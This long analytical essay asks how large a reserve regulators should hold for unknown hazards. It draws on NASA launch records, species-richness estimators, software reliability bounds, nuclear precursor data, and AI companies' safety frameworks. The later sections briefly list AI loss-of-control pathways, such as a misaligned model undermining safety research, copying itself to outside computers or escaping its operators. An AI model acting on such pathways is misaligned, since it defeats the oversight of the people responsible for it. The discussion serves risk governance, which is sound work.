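A reserve for surprises should shrink as a system gains experience, because each failure reveals a fault that engineers can correct. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the early flights of the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz, and found that the total chance of loss halved in about 40 flights for each. They used this rate to approximate how fast the risk from surprises fell, since surprises made up most of the risk on early flights.

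For a system that starts with K at 5, and whose known risk stays the same, the reserve would fall like this:

| Flights completed | K | Reserve fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80% |
| 40 | 3 | 67% |
| 80 | 2 | 50% |
| 120 | 1.5 | 33% |

The reserve falls slowly at first, even though the surprise risk halves. After 125 flights the reserve would still be about 30%, while the margin table allows zero. The table also requires separate evidence that the risk has levelled off, and this calculation suggests that the condition is essential, since a count of flights is not enough.

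Hamlin's results are a more serious challenge to the smooth curve because they show the Shuttle's risk falling in steps. There was no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main hazards. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40%, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. A manager who followed the 40-flight rule would have cut the reserve for surprises by about a third before *Challenger*, when the risk was as high as ever.

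Risk can also go back up. In the late 1990s, after more than 80 Shuttle flights, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a government directive. More foam broke off and hit the orbiter, and the chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%. A reserve that could only shrink with experience would have been too small for the modified vehicle.

It would be safer to release the reserve when engineers find and correct a hazard, and to restore some of it when they change the design. The number of flights would then roughly indicate how much opportunity engineers had had to discover faults. Flights can also accumulate slowly. The Shuttle averaged between four and five a year, so 40 flights took about nine years.

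### Whether NASA adopted the margins

NASA published the idea as guidance but left programmes much freedom. Its *System Safety Handbook* calls for a reserve, and the second volume includes the analysis behind the margin table. Benjamin and colleagues say their figures indicate typical margins and are "not meant to be prescriptive for all applications". They recommend other data and methods where these fit better. When Dezfuli and colleagues wrote in 2014, NASA's safety office was still investigating how to set an initial margin and how to reduce it over time.

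Later work moved towards estimating early risk from flight records. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) examined SpaceX's Falcon 9 with NASA's commercial crew programme in mind. A Bayesian model starts with an estimate from earlier systems and revises it after each success or failure, so a rocket's own record gradually replaces the experience of Atlas and Delta. This is much more useful for a rocket that flies often without people before it carries a crew than for a vehicle that carries astronauts on one of its first flights, when it has few flights of its own to learn from.

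Goddard Space Flight Center's 2025 rules set aside a margin for unknown unknowns, but in quantities such as mass and power. A spacecraft can have plenty of spare mass and still have no allowance for accidents that its risk model omits.

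## Estimating undiscovered hazards from the history of discovery

NASA's analysts took their multipliers from older rockets and reactors because a new spacecraft has no operating record. When a system has run for years, its record shows how often its operators still meet something new. If many kinds of incident have happened only once, there are probably many more that haven't happened yet, whereas few probably remain if nearly every incident repeats an earlier one. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught.

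### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Suppose a chemical plant has recorded 120 incidents and sorted them into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds have happened once, six have happened twice, and the other twelve account for the remaining 96 incidents.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind as f1/n, where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of incidents. For the plant, this is 12/120, or 10%. The reasoning is that 12 of the 120 incidents would each be of a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 119.

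Chao's estimate gives the number of kinds that exist but haven't appeared:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Here f2 is the number of kinds seen twice, so the plant has at least 144/12, or 12, unseen kinds. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show that the formula follows from assuming that each kind happens at random and equally often, λ times on average over the period. The number of kinds seen once should then be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. The plant's counts give λ/2 = 6/12, so λ is 1 and the number never seen is 12/1, or 12.

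In reality, some kinds are far rarer than others. The rarest add to the unseen total but rarely appear in the counts, which is why *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes the estimate as a minimum. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. If only three kinds had happened twice, it would double to 24.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how many kinds of incident remain unseen and estimating the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The plant might have 12 unseen kinds or 1,000 much rarer ones, and that chance could be 10% in both cases. The chance is more useful than the count for setting a reserve.

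But 120 incidents are too few to estimate it precisely. *STADS* (Böhme 2018), a paper on software testing, cites a result by Robbins that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/n. For 120 incidents, that guarantees only that the typical error is at most about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate.

*A Comparative Study of Enumeration Techniques for Free-Roaming Dogs in Rural Baramati*, a survey in India, shows how low an early estimate can be. Each dog counts as a "kind" here. After two sessions the surveyors had seen 154 dogs, and an estimate based on how many sessions each dog appeared in put the total at 220 (95% range 192 to 268). By the seventh session they had seen 263 dogs, and the same method gave 375. An estimate based on all sightings did better, starting at 349 and ending at 392.

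Schmitz and Rahmann found a similar pattern when they tested many of these methods on real and simulated data. Simple methods based on kinds seen once often gave accurate minimums, but they tended to underestimate the total when some kinds were much rarer than others and the sample was only 1–5% of the population.

*Saved in translation* (2026), which applies Chao's formula to lost medieval literature, takes the view that a reliable minimum is worth more than an inaccurate best estimate. That makes sense for a historian, but a regulator who sizes a reserve from a minimum will usually set aside too little.

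### Comparing two lists

A new plant has no incidents to count, but two teams can list its hazards separately and use capture–recapture to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally likely to find any hazard, its 30 are also half of the total:

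total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 50 different hazards, so they have missed about 10. If the lists had only 10 hazards in common, the estimated total would be 120. The teams would have listed 60 and missed 60.

The calculation works only if the teams are independent, and that is hard to arrange. Engineers who trained together and read the same accident reports tend to overlook the same hazards. If the plant had 100 hazards, 40 of which neither team could have imagined, the two lists would be identical to those in the first example and the estimate would still be 60. Fish stock assessments have the same weakness, since an error shared by all of them doesn't make them disagree. Teams with different specialities can make the estimate too high. Chemists and electricians may list few of the same hazards even if together they have covered nearly everything, and two descriptions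 of one hazard can be mistaken for two hazards.

A third team offers a partial check. If the total of 60 is right, about a sixth of the hazards that team lists should be new, or 4 out of 24. Finding 12 new ones would suggest that the first two teams had missed far more than 10. But a third team with the same blind spots would miss the same 40.

### A ceiling on the failure rate

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield set a worst-case limit on how often a program could fail after a long period of use, given an estimate of how many faults it had at the start. Programmers soon find and fix faults that cause frequent failures, and faults that rarely cause failures add little to the failure rate, so the worst fault is one that causes failures at an intermediate rate.

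A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden through a period of use t. Its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is λ × e^(−λt). This is largest when λ equals 1/t, where it comes to 1/(e × t), with e about 2.718. For N initial faults:

expected failure rate after t ≤ N ÷ (e × t)

A program that starts with 10 faults and runs for 1,000 hours should then fail at most once per 272 hours on average. After 10,000 hours, it should fail at most once per 2,718 hours. Using this formula to show that a program meets aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per hour would take about 370 million hours of use, even if the program started with only one fault.

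N is the number of faults in the program at the start, not the number still there. The formula allows for the likelihood that programmers have removed some of them. If engineers knew that all 10 faults remained after the 1,000 hours, the limit wouldn't apply. If each of those 10 faults caused a failure once per 1,000 hours, the program would fail once per 100 hours.

Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that people use the program in the same way throughout, that programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that a fix doesn't affect other faults. If diagnosis is slow, the limit on the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of failures needed to identify a fault. If it takes three failures, the limit after 1,000 hours triples to one failure per 91 hours.

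The formula is closely related to Good–Turing. If the chemical plant's 120 incidents happened over 10 years, it had 12 a year, and 10% of 12 is 1.2 incidents of a new kind a year. If the original pool was the 30 seen and 12 unseen kinds, the ceiling is 42/(e × 10), or about 1.5 a year. But the 12 unseen kinds are a minimum, so the ceiling could be higher. With 100 kinds at the start, it would be 3.7 a year.

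Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several failure records. In an experiment with 31 known faults and stable test inputs, most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. The one large exception came from a fault that a correction had introduced. For two industrial data sets and a telephone switch, they assumed 1.5 times as many faults as engineers had found. The industrial software sometimes did worse than the limit, perhaps because people had started to use it differently. The switch sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, but its reliability dropped when engineers installed it at new sites.

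These comparisons are encouraging, but they weren't forecasts, because Bishop and Bloomfield took the number of faults from the same records. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the theory to programs that probably have no faults, which can have a high chance of never failing.

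### Software tests and driving data

The best evidence that these forecasts can work comes from software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that make it fail. Böhme treated each input as an animal and the path it took through the program's code as its species. He ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and compared the estimates with what the fuzzer went on to find. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing continued, even though this fuzzer bases new inputs on its earlier discoveries and so doesn't sample at random.

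Software is an unusually favourable case because a fuzzer can produce millions of inputs, a computer sorts them the same way every time, and the program doesn't change during the test.

The estimate is useful even when testing has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing figure is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. An input that exposed an error would be a new kind, so an error can't be more likely than a new kind of input. If 20 paths have been followed exactly once after 10 million inputs, the chance is at most about 2 in a million. But the bound applies only to inputs that the fuzzer would generate. An attacker who looks for a harmful input may find it much sooner.

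Developers of automated cars want to know whether their recorded drives include every kind of traffic situation. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary unseen category with a chosen probability, then calculates how many recorded situations would be enough to include it. A category that makes up 1 in 1,000 situations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 recorded situations, while one that makes up 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 for the same chance.

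A developer with 300,000 recorded situations can therefore be fairly confident of having seen any particular category at least that common. Rarer categories could still be missing. If one has a probability of 1 in a million per situation, a fleet that goes through a billion situations would meet it about 1,000 times.

### Reactor events that the models had left out

Nuclear regulators can compare real events with lists that analysts drew up in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines operating problems at US reactors and calls one a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million, or had at least that probability of leading to core damage. The NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (2005) found that 43 of the 163 precursors from fiscal years 1993 to 2004 (about 26%) involved a failure or a starting event that the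 plant's own risk assessment had not explicitly modelled.

Unmodelled precursors were a quarter of the count but at least two-thirds of the risk, as measured by an NRC index. The index adds up the precursors' estimated core damage probabilities, counting a long-lasting defect in each year that it existed. Four precursors, two at Point Beach in Wisconsin and two at D.C. Cook in Michigan, made up 47% of the total, and all four were unmodelled. Three others made up another 27%. Two of those three were also unmodelled, and their probabilities imply that they contributed about 22 of the 27 percentage points.

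If the same were true of all core damage risk, K would be about 3, close to the tripling inferred from the record of actual core melts. I don't put much weight on this agreement. "Unmodelled" here means missing from one plant's assessment, and engineers elsewhere knew about many of the mechanisms, such as fires and bursting steam pipes. The NRC also warns that its precursor totals leave out some accidents and can count others twice. The total matched the plants' own risk estimates to within an order of magnitude, which is too loose to rule out a factor of 3.

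Lists can also give too much weight to a hazard. *The Accident Sequence Precursor program*, an earlier review, found that events in 1984–85 broadly matched the predictions for boiling-water reactors. But the small coolant leaks that analysts had predicted for pressurised-water reactors, and that had occurred in earlier years, did not appear.

### What distorts the counts

The result depends heavily on how finely people divide incidents into kinds. If the chemical plant used only "equipment failure" and "human error", neither kind would have occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. If it also recorded the date, the weather and the operator's name, all 120 incidents would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how quickly the number of kinds can grow in driving data. Three independent yes-or-no features,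 such as whether there is oncoming traffic, give 8 kinds of situation, and by the same rule ten give 1,024.

The reactor data have the same problem. Ten of the 43 unmodelled precursors were cracks in the housings of control rod mechanisms, each at a different plant. Classifying them by failure mechanism gives one kind seen ten times, while classifying them by plant gives ten kinds seen once each.

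*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to machine-learning systems, treats deciding what counts as one kind as a key step. Immunologists face the same choice when they decide which cells belong to one family, as *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* discusses. For a reserve, it is reasonable to count two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have stopped both, and to settle this rule before calculating the result.

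Sorting mistakes matter most for the kinds seen once. If three of the plant's 12 such kinds were misfiled common incidents, the estimated chance of a new kind would fall from 10% to 7.5%, and the estimated minimum number of unseen kinds from 12 to about 7. Biologists have the same problem when they count species from DNA, because a reading error can look like a rare species. Many delete everything seen once, but that would make the Good–Turing estimate zero. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* instead estimates how many of the species seen once are real.

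Changes in reporting rules can also create apparent discoveries. Around 2000 the NRC began to analyse problems that it had previously screened out, including some involving fires and floods, and this added 23 precursors. Without knowing about the change, a reader might have mistaken the increase for a rise in unexpected problems at reactors. Incidents are also not always independent. The blackout of August 14, 2003 produced eight precursors in one day, and counting them as eight separate events overstates how much information the record contains.

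All these methods also assume a fixed pool of hazards. A new design or a new use can add to the pool, as NASA's change to the Shuttle's foam did after more than 80 flights. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo address real use that differs from the tests, but their method applies only to known differences.

Operators can at least watch for signs that the pool has changed. If each incident has a 10% chance of revealing a new kind, the plant should expect about 2 new kinds in its next 20 incidents, and would see 6 or more only about 1% of the time. Six would suggest that the pool has changed but wouldn't prove it. The original 120 incidents are also consistent with a true chance nearer 20%, which would make 6 new kinds unremarkable.

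### From new kinds to a share of the risk

A 10% chance that the next incident is new doesn't mean that the reserve should be 10%. The reserve has to cover a share of the risk, so someone also has to estimate how harmful a new kind of incident is compared with a familiar one. If u is the chance that an incident is new and s is the ratio of the average harms, then:

share of risk from new kinds = (u × s) ÷ (u × s + 1 − u)

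For the chemical plant, with u at 10%:

| Average harm of a new kind, compared with a familiar kind (s) | Share of risk from new kinds (r) | Underestimation factor (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 1.11 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 53% | 2.11 |
| 30 times | 77% | 4.33 |

New kinds of hazard could well be more harmful, because nobody has designed a safeguard against them. In the NRC's figures, the average unmodelled precursor contributed at least six times as much risk as the average modelled one. At that ratio the plant would need a reserve of 40%. But the ratio depends mostly on six precursors, and a few more or fewer like them would change it considerably.

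The calculation also leaves out underappreciated hazards. Foam had hit the Shuttle many times before it destroyed *Columbia*, so a count of new kinds of hazard would not have included it.

The ratio is even harder to estimate when the total target is for a catastrophe that has never happened. Because the record contains no catastrophic harm to average, analysts have to judge how likely each minor incident was to become a disaster. The NRC can do this because it has a model of each plant and can work out which other safeguards would also have had to fail. Without such a model, the size of the reserve depends mainly on a guess at s, even if analysts have counted the incidents carefully.

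## What AI safety frameworks and rules hold back for the unknown

No AI developer or regulator seems to have published a total risk target for AI. Nobody can therefore compare the risk revealed by AI incidents with a numerical goal, as nuclear regulators can, or hold back a stated share of the total for unknown hazards. AI companies and the European Union instead rely mainly on limits on what a model can do, a safety margin of unspecified size, and duties to keep looking for new dangers.

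### Risk levels in words

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer report that neither this policy nor the frameworks they reviewed from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stated how much residual risk was acceptable. Those four companies have since issued newer versions of their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

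Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", although it is quite precise about capabilities. For example, it lists progress at twice the earlier rate as one sign that AI has automated AI research.

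The new policy no longer commits Anthropic to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on many developers, which also makes any total target harder to apply. If ten companies each created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000, so someone would have to divide the total target among the companies before each could divide its share among hazards.

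Anthropic publishes its estimates of overall risk in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimated risk rose tenfold if those words meant 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but only doubled if they meant 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, so an outsider can't tell how much of a reserve the increase would have used.

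Verbal ratings can also be hard to justify. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material and still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds, as Anthropic's policy notes. Such thresholds determine which harms are serious enough to count, but they don't limit how probable those harms may be.

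### The EU's safety margin

The EU does ask for a margin. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and providers can meet some of these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a provider first identifies the "systemic risks" from its model. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It then develops scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

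To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the provider normally defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It applies them with a safety margin, and it may proceed only if each identified risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
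- the assessment, for example if tests fail to bring out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example if somebody gets around them or switches them off

The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify a size or a level of confidence. Providers therefore have about as much freedom as US states have under the Clean Water Act. They must give details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary of their report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

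A developer could adopt the wording on safety margins in METR's framework template without choosing a number. The template included "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" among the principles for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, alongside test results, threat modelling, and the scale and probability of harm.

The EU rule requires measurable risk tiers, but a tier can be defined by a score on a capability test, with no probability of harm. The Future of Life Institute's summary, that the rule requires "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", therefore makes it sound stricter than it is.

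### Whether the margin covers unidentified risks

Most of the wording concerns errors about risks already identified. A provider applies its criteria, with the margin, to "each identified systemic risk", and it can't set criteria for a risk that nobody has identified.

But the identified risks are broad categories. Suppose a model escapes its operators' control by a route missing from the provider's scenarios. The route is an unknown hazard, but the harm still falls under "loss of control", and a margin on that category could absorb it. The code's glossary also defines "systemic risk assessment" to include identifying risks, so on a literal reading, a margin for the limitations of assessments should allow for an incomplete list of risks. The reference to past accuracy suggests sizing the margin by checking how often earlier assessments missed something important.

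The margin can reasonably cover unlisted routes to a listed kind of harm, but probably not a kind of harm that is missing from the list.

A safety margin measured in capability may not help much against routes to harm that a framework doesn't list. Suppose a provider believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a hacking test, and sets its limit at 50%. The 10-point gap protects against a test that underestimates the model or a model that improves after release. But if the model can cause the same damage by persuading employees to hand over their passwords, a lower hacking score provides no protection.

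The requirement that *overall* risk be acceptable could fill this gap, because it isn't limited to individual entries on a list. However, the code has no rule for combining risks, and providers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be added to give a total from which to subtract a reserve.

### Searching for new risks

The code relies more on searching for unknown hazards than on holding a reserve for them. Signatories must run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, monitor the model after release, and gather other information, for example by interviewing experts or studying past incidents. They must update their report to the AI Office if a serious incident or near miss undermines their case for safety, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models.

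These duties could lead providers to discover many unknown hazards before a disaster. But the rules for open-ended tests apply to each identified risk, so a provider could comply without testing for anything outside its existing risk categories.

The code also lets a provider skip independent external testing if a new model is similar to one that has already passed. The new model must not score higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and it must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The provider must also not "reasonably foresee" any materially different scenario. The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when providers judge the first two conditions but not the third, where an unknown hazard would matter most.

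When the European Commission published the code, the experts who had chaired the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, the regulator would depend heavily on providers to notice risks missing from their own lists.

### The claim that nothing important is missing

Anthropic's 2025 policy instead required a compelling case that none of the threat models the company wasn't evaluating carried substantial risk. If that were true, there would be little need for a reserve for unknown hazards.

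Collman and colleagues point out that the same policy left out the risk from highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough. Anthropic knew of this risk, just as scientists know of climate feedbacks they can't yet quantify, so it was not an unknown hazard.

They also argue that the case has to cover all the unevaluated threat models together. If 40 threat models were missing from the list and each carried 1% of the highest tolerable risk, none would be substantial, but together they would use 40% of the total. Showing that each omission is small therefore shows that a reserve is unnecessary only if there are also few omissions.

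In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed eight pathways by which misaligned models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying themselves to outside computers. It then divided the total expected harm into harm through those pathways, harm through any pathway it had not listed, and harm from models that somebody had deliberately made misaligned. It judged the harm through unlisted pathways to be low, mainly because it had thought carefully about the possibilities and had come up with only these eight.

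Writing the term down is an improvement, because readers can see that the conclusion depends on it. But the people who wrote a list are poorly placed to judge what it leaves out. Outside reviewers could test the claim by listing pathways themselves before reading Anthropic's list. If they listed ten and five were among Anthropic's eight, the capture–recapture estimate would be 8 × 10 ÷ 5, or 16, pathways in total. The two lists would contain 13 of them, so both would have missed 3. With so few pathways the estimate would be rough, and it would be too low if the reviewers tended to miss the same pathways as Anthropic, but it would still be better evidence than Anthropic's confidence in its own list.

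### MIRI's demand for numbers

In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, Collman and colleagues want developers to publish the total risk they expect to create, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates they accept in their tests, and the residual risk they will tolerate. They also want developers to explain how they reached each figure, and to include "unknown unknowns" in the total, even if that part is a guess.

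They give OpenAI credit for promising, in its 2023 framework, to search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". But they object that searching does not protect against a hazard until somebody finds it. A developer therefore also needs precautions that work in the meantime.

MIRI researchers argue, in part, that mature industries assume they have missed something and allow for it. Those industries do this with physical safeguards, such as backup systems in aircraft and containment buildings around reactors, but much less often with numbers. The researchers want AI companies to set a numerical allowance that aviation and nuclear regulators, with far more operating experience to draw on, have mostly not required. The demand may still be justified, because the researchers believe that advanced AI can threaten humanity as a whole, which a plane crash can't.

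They also expect honest estimates to be high enough to make further scaling look reckless. Developers who disagree would presumably publish much lower ones. Even so, two published estimates would help others see where the two sides disagree, which is difficult when one side has only called the risk "low".

They also note that when attackers look for the weakest point, protecting 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks. This is a problem for reserves too. A regulator who believed its list of routes was 99% complete might hold back 1% of the total risk target, but attackers who found the missing route could cause most of the harm through it.

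### The case for capability thresholds

Developers have good reasons to limit capabilities instead of probabilities. They can test before release whether a model helps a novice with the steps of making a weapon, but the probability that somebody will use it to attack a city depends on people the developers know nothing about.

Thresholds have also led to safeguards. In a review of its policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic reports that its standard for chemical and biological risks prompted it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

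A threshold could protect against unlisted hazards. OpenAI's 2023 framework described its risk categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. Google DeepMind looked for the minimal capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main foreseeable routes. If every route to a catastrophe requires one of a few capabilities, limiting those capabilities also blocks the routes that nobody has described. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures can also protect against unlisted hazards.

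Collman and colleagues doubt that such a minimal set exists. A model might be able to help create an engineered pathogen if it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill, or is extremely good at planning and delegating. They also note that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A buffer below the threshold can partly make up for a test that underestimates an ability, but not for testing the wrong ability.

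### Starting from a tolerable level of harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues for risk tiers based on expected harm, with specific safeguards for each tier. Defining an unacceptable level would force people to decide how much risk they will accept.

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people counts as 10 deaths a year. Suppose a tier's upper limit is 10 expected deaths a year, and the listed scenarios for a system add up to 8. The system belongs in that tier only if the underestimation factor K is no more than 1.25. If missing scenarios bring the true figure to 12, the system has safeguards meant for a less dangerous system.

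*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator could use such a limit. Developers would map the steps from each hazard to the harm and estimate the likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit the work. Before certifying a model for deployment, regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. The paper leaves policymakers to set that tolerance.

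An unallocated reserve would fit easily into this scheme, because the regulator could subtract it from the tolerance before making the comparison.

Getting an estimate worth adjusting is harder. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't trace the whole path to harm. Most published measurements are of capabilities, which are only one input to a risk estimate. An AI estimate that left out whole domains would be too incomplete for a multiplier like NASA's, so developers would first have to assess the dangers they already know about.

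Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, such as aviation's single-failure rule, that a system must meet however unlikely the failure seems. Such strong guarantees are difficult for current AI because developers train models instead of designing each part, and so lack a complete blueprint of how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, AI regulators will find it harder than aviation regulators to manage without a numerical reserve.

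## Estimating the reserve that unknown AI threat models would need

Four kinds of evidence could help a regulator choose a reserve for unknown AI threat models: past surprises in other technologies, gaps in existing lists of AI risks, experts' guesses about the unforeseen, and the record of early threat lists. This section compares them using a hypothetical government that accepts at most a 10 in a million chance per year, from all AI systems together, of an event that kills at least a million people.

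That target is only an illustration, but it is fairly close to levels of risk people have accepted elsewhere. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor estimates that the highest yearly risk industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The reserve fractions below would be the same for any target, because every method produces a ratio.

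### Borrowing NASA's multipliers

NASA's analysts suggested a margin for each type of programme, depending on its technology, time pressure, priorities and management. Frontier AI fits the technology condition well. Benjamin and colleagues cite a theory of design failures in which engineers enlarge a satisfactory design until it goes beyond their experience. AI developers do this deliberately, since they make models more capable largely by training them with more computing power and data. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that when a component serves several functions, its failure can spread in unexpected ways. This warning applies to AI because a single model may serve thousands of different products.

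Another of their warning signs is responsibility divided among suppliers without enough oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation worked in metric units and another in imperial. Responsibility for AI is similarly divided between the company that trains a model and the companies that build products with it.

Time pressure is harder to measure from outside, but since AI developers compete with each other, it is reasonable to assume the pressure is at least "significant". The remaining conditions are whether safety comes before cost and schedule, and whether managers listen to their engineers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides some indirect evidence by scoring developers' safety frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic,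 with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 54%. Low scores are natural in a young industry and don't prove that a company puts its schedule first. But the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not easily predict what a company would decide, so a regulator would have little basis for crediting it with putting safety first.

With that credit, the NASA table gives a reserve of 67%. Without it, the reserve is 80%, or up to 90% if time pressure is extreme and the technology is well beyond existing knowledge. These reserves would leave 3.3, 2 or 1 of the illustrative 10 in a million for the listed threat models. The reserve might need to exceed 90%, because Benjamin and colleagues note that other research suggests larger multipliers.

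For unlisted hazards alone, the closest match is the threefold underestimate inferred from three reactor accidents, which corresponds to a reserve of 67%.

A more basic problem is that the multipliers don't currently apply to AI, because they require a full-scope estimate of the known risk and most published AI assessments cover a single domain.

Suppose a developer assesses only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calculates a risk of 2 in a million a year. Multiplying by 5 gives 10 in a million, which just meets the target. But if the developer had also assessed loss of control and found another 3 in a million, the known risk would be 5 in a million and the estimated total 25 in a million. To get that total from the partial estimate of 2 in a million, the government would need a multiplier of 12.5, or a reserve of 92%. Most of the increase would be for a danger that the developer knew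 about but had not assessed.

The calculations inside each domain may also be badly wrong. Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out how one event changes the probability of another. If an attack has four independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it succeeds 1 time in 10,000. But attackers who complete the first two steps are probably skilled. If their chance on each of the last two is 50%, the attack succeeds 1 time in 400, or 25 times as often. In this example, wrongly assuming independence causes an error larger than NASA's largest multiplier, even though the threat model is already on the list.

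Many developers have only capability scores, and multiplying a hacking-test score by five is meaningless. The 80–90% figure is therefore best understood as what NASA's experience would suggest if someone had thoroughly estimated the known risk.

### Comparing lists of AI risks

Another approach is to estimate how much a typical list of risks leaves out by comparing it with other people's lists. The largest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that sorts risks from published frameworks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

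The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and misses the other two-thirds. If every subdomain carried equal risk, a regulator who relied on an average framework would need a reserve of 67%, which covers a K of 3. The regulator would need only 17% with the most thorough framework, which covers 20 subdomains, and 96% with the narrowest, which covers one. In the first edition, even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks, according to CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory.

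The assumption of equal risk is very doubtful for a target that concerns mass deaths. The subdomains include toxic content and the economic value of creative work, which are unlikely to kill a million people. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was, so somebody has to guess how the average missing subdomain compares with the average listed one:

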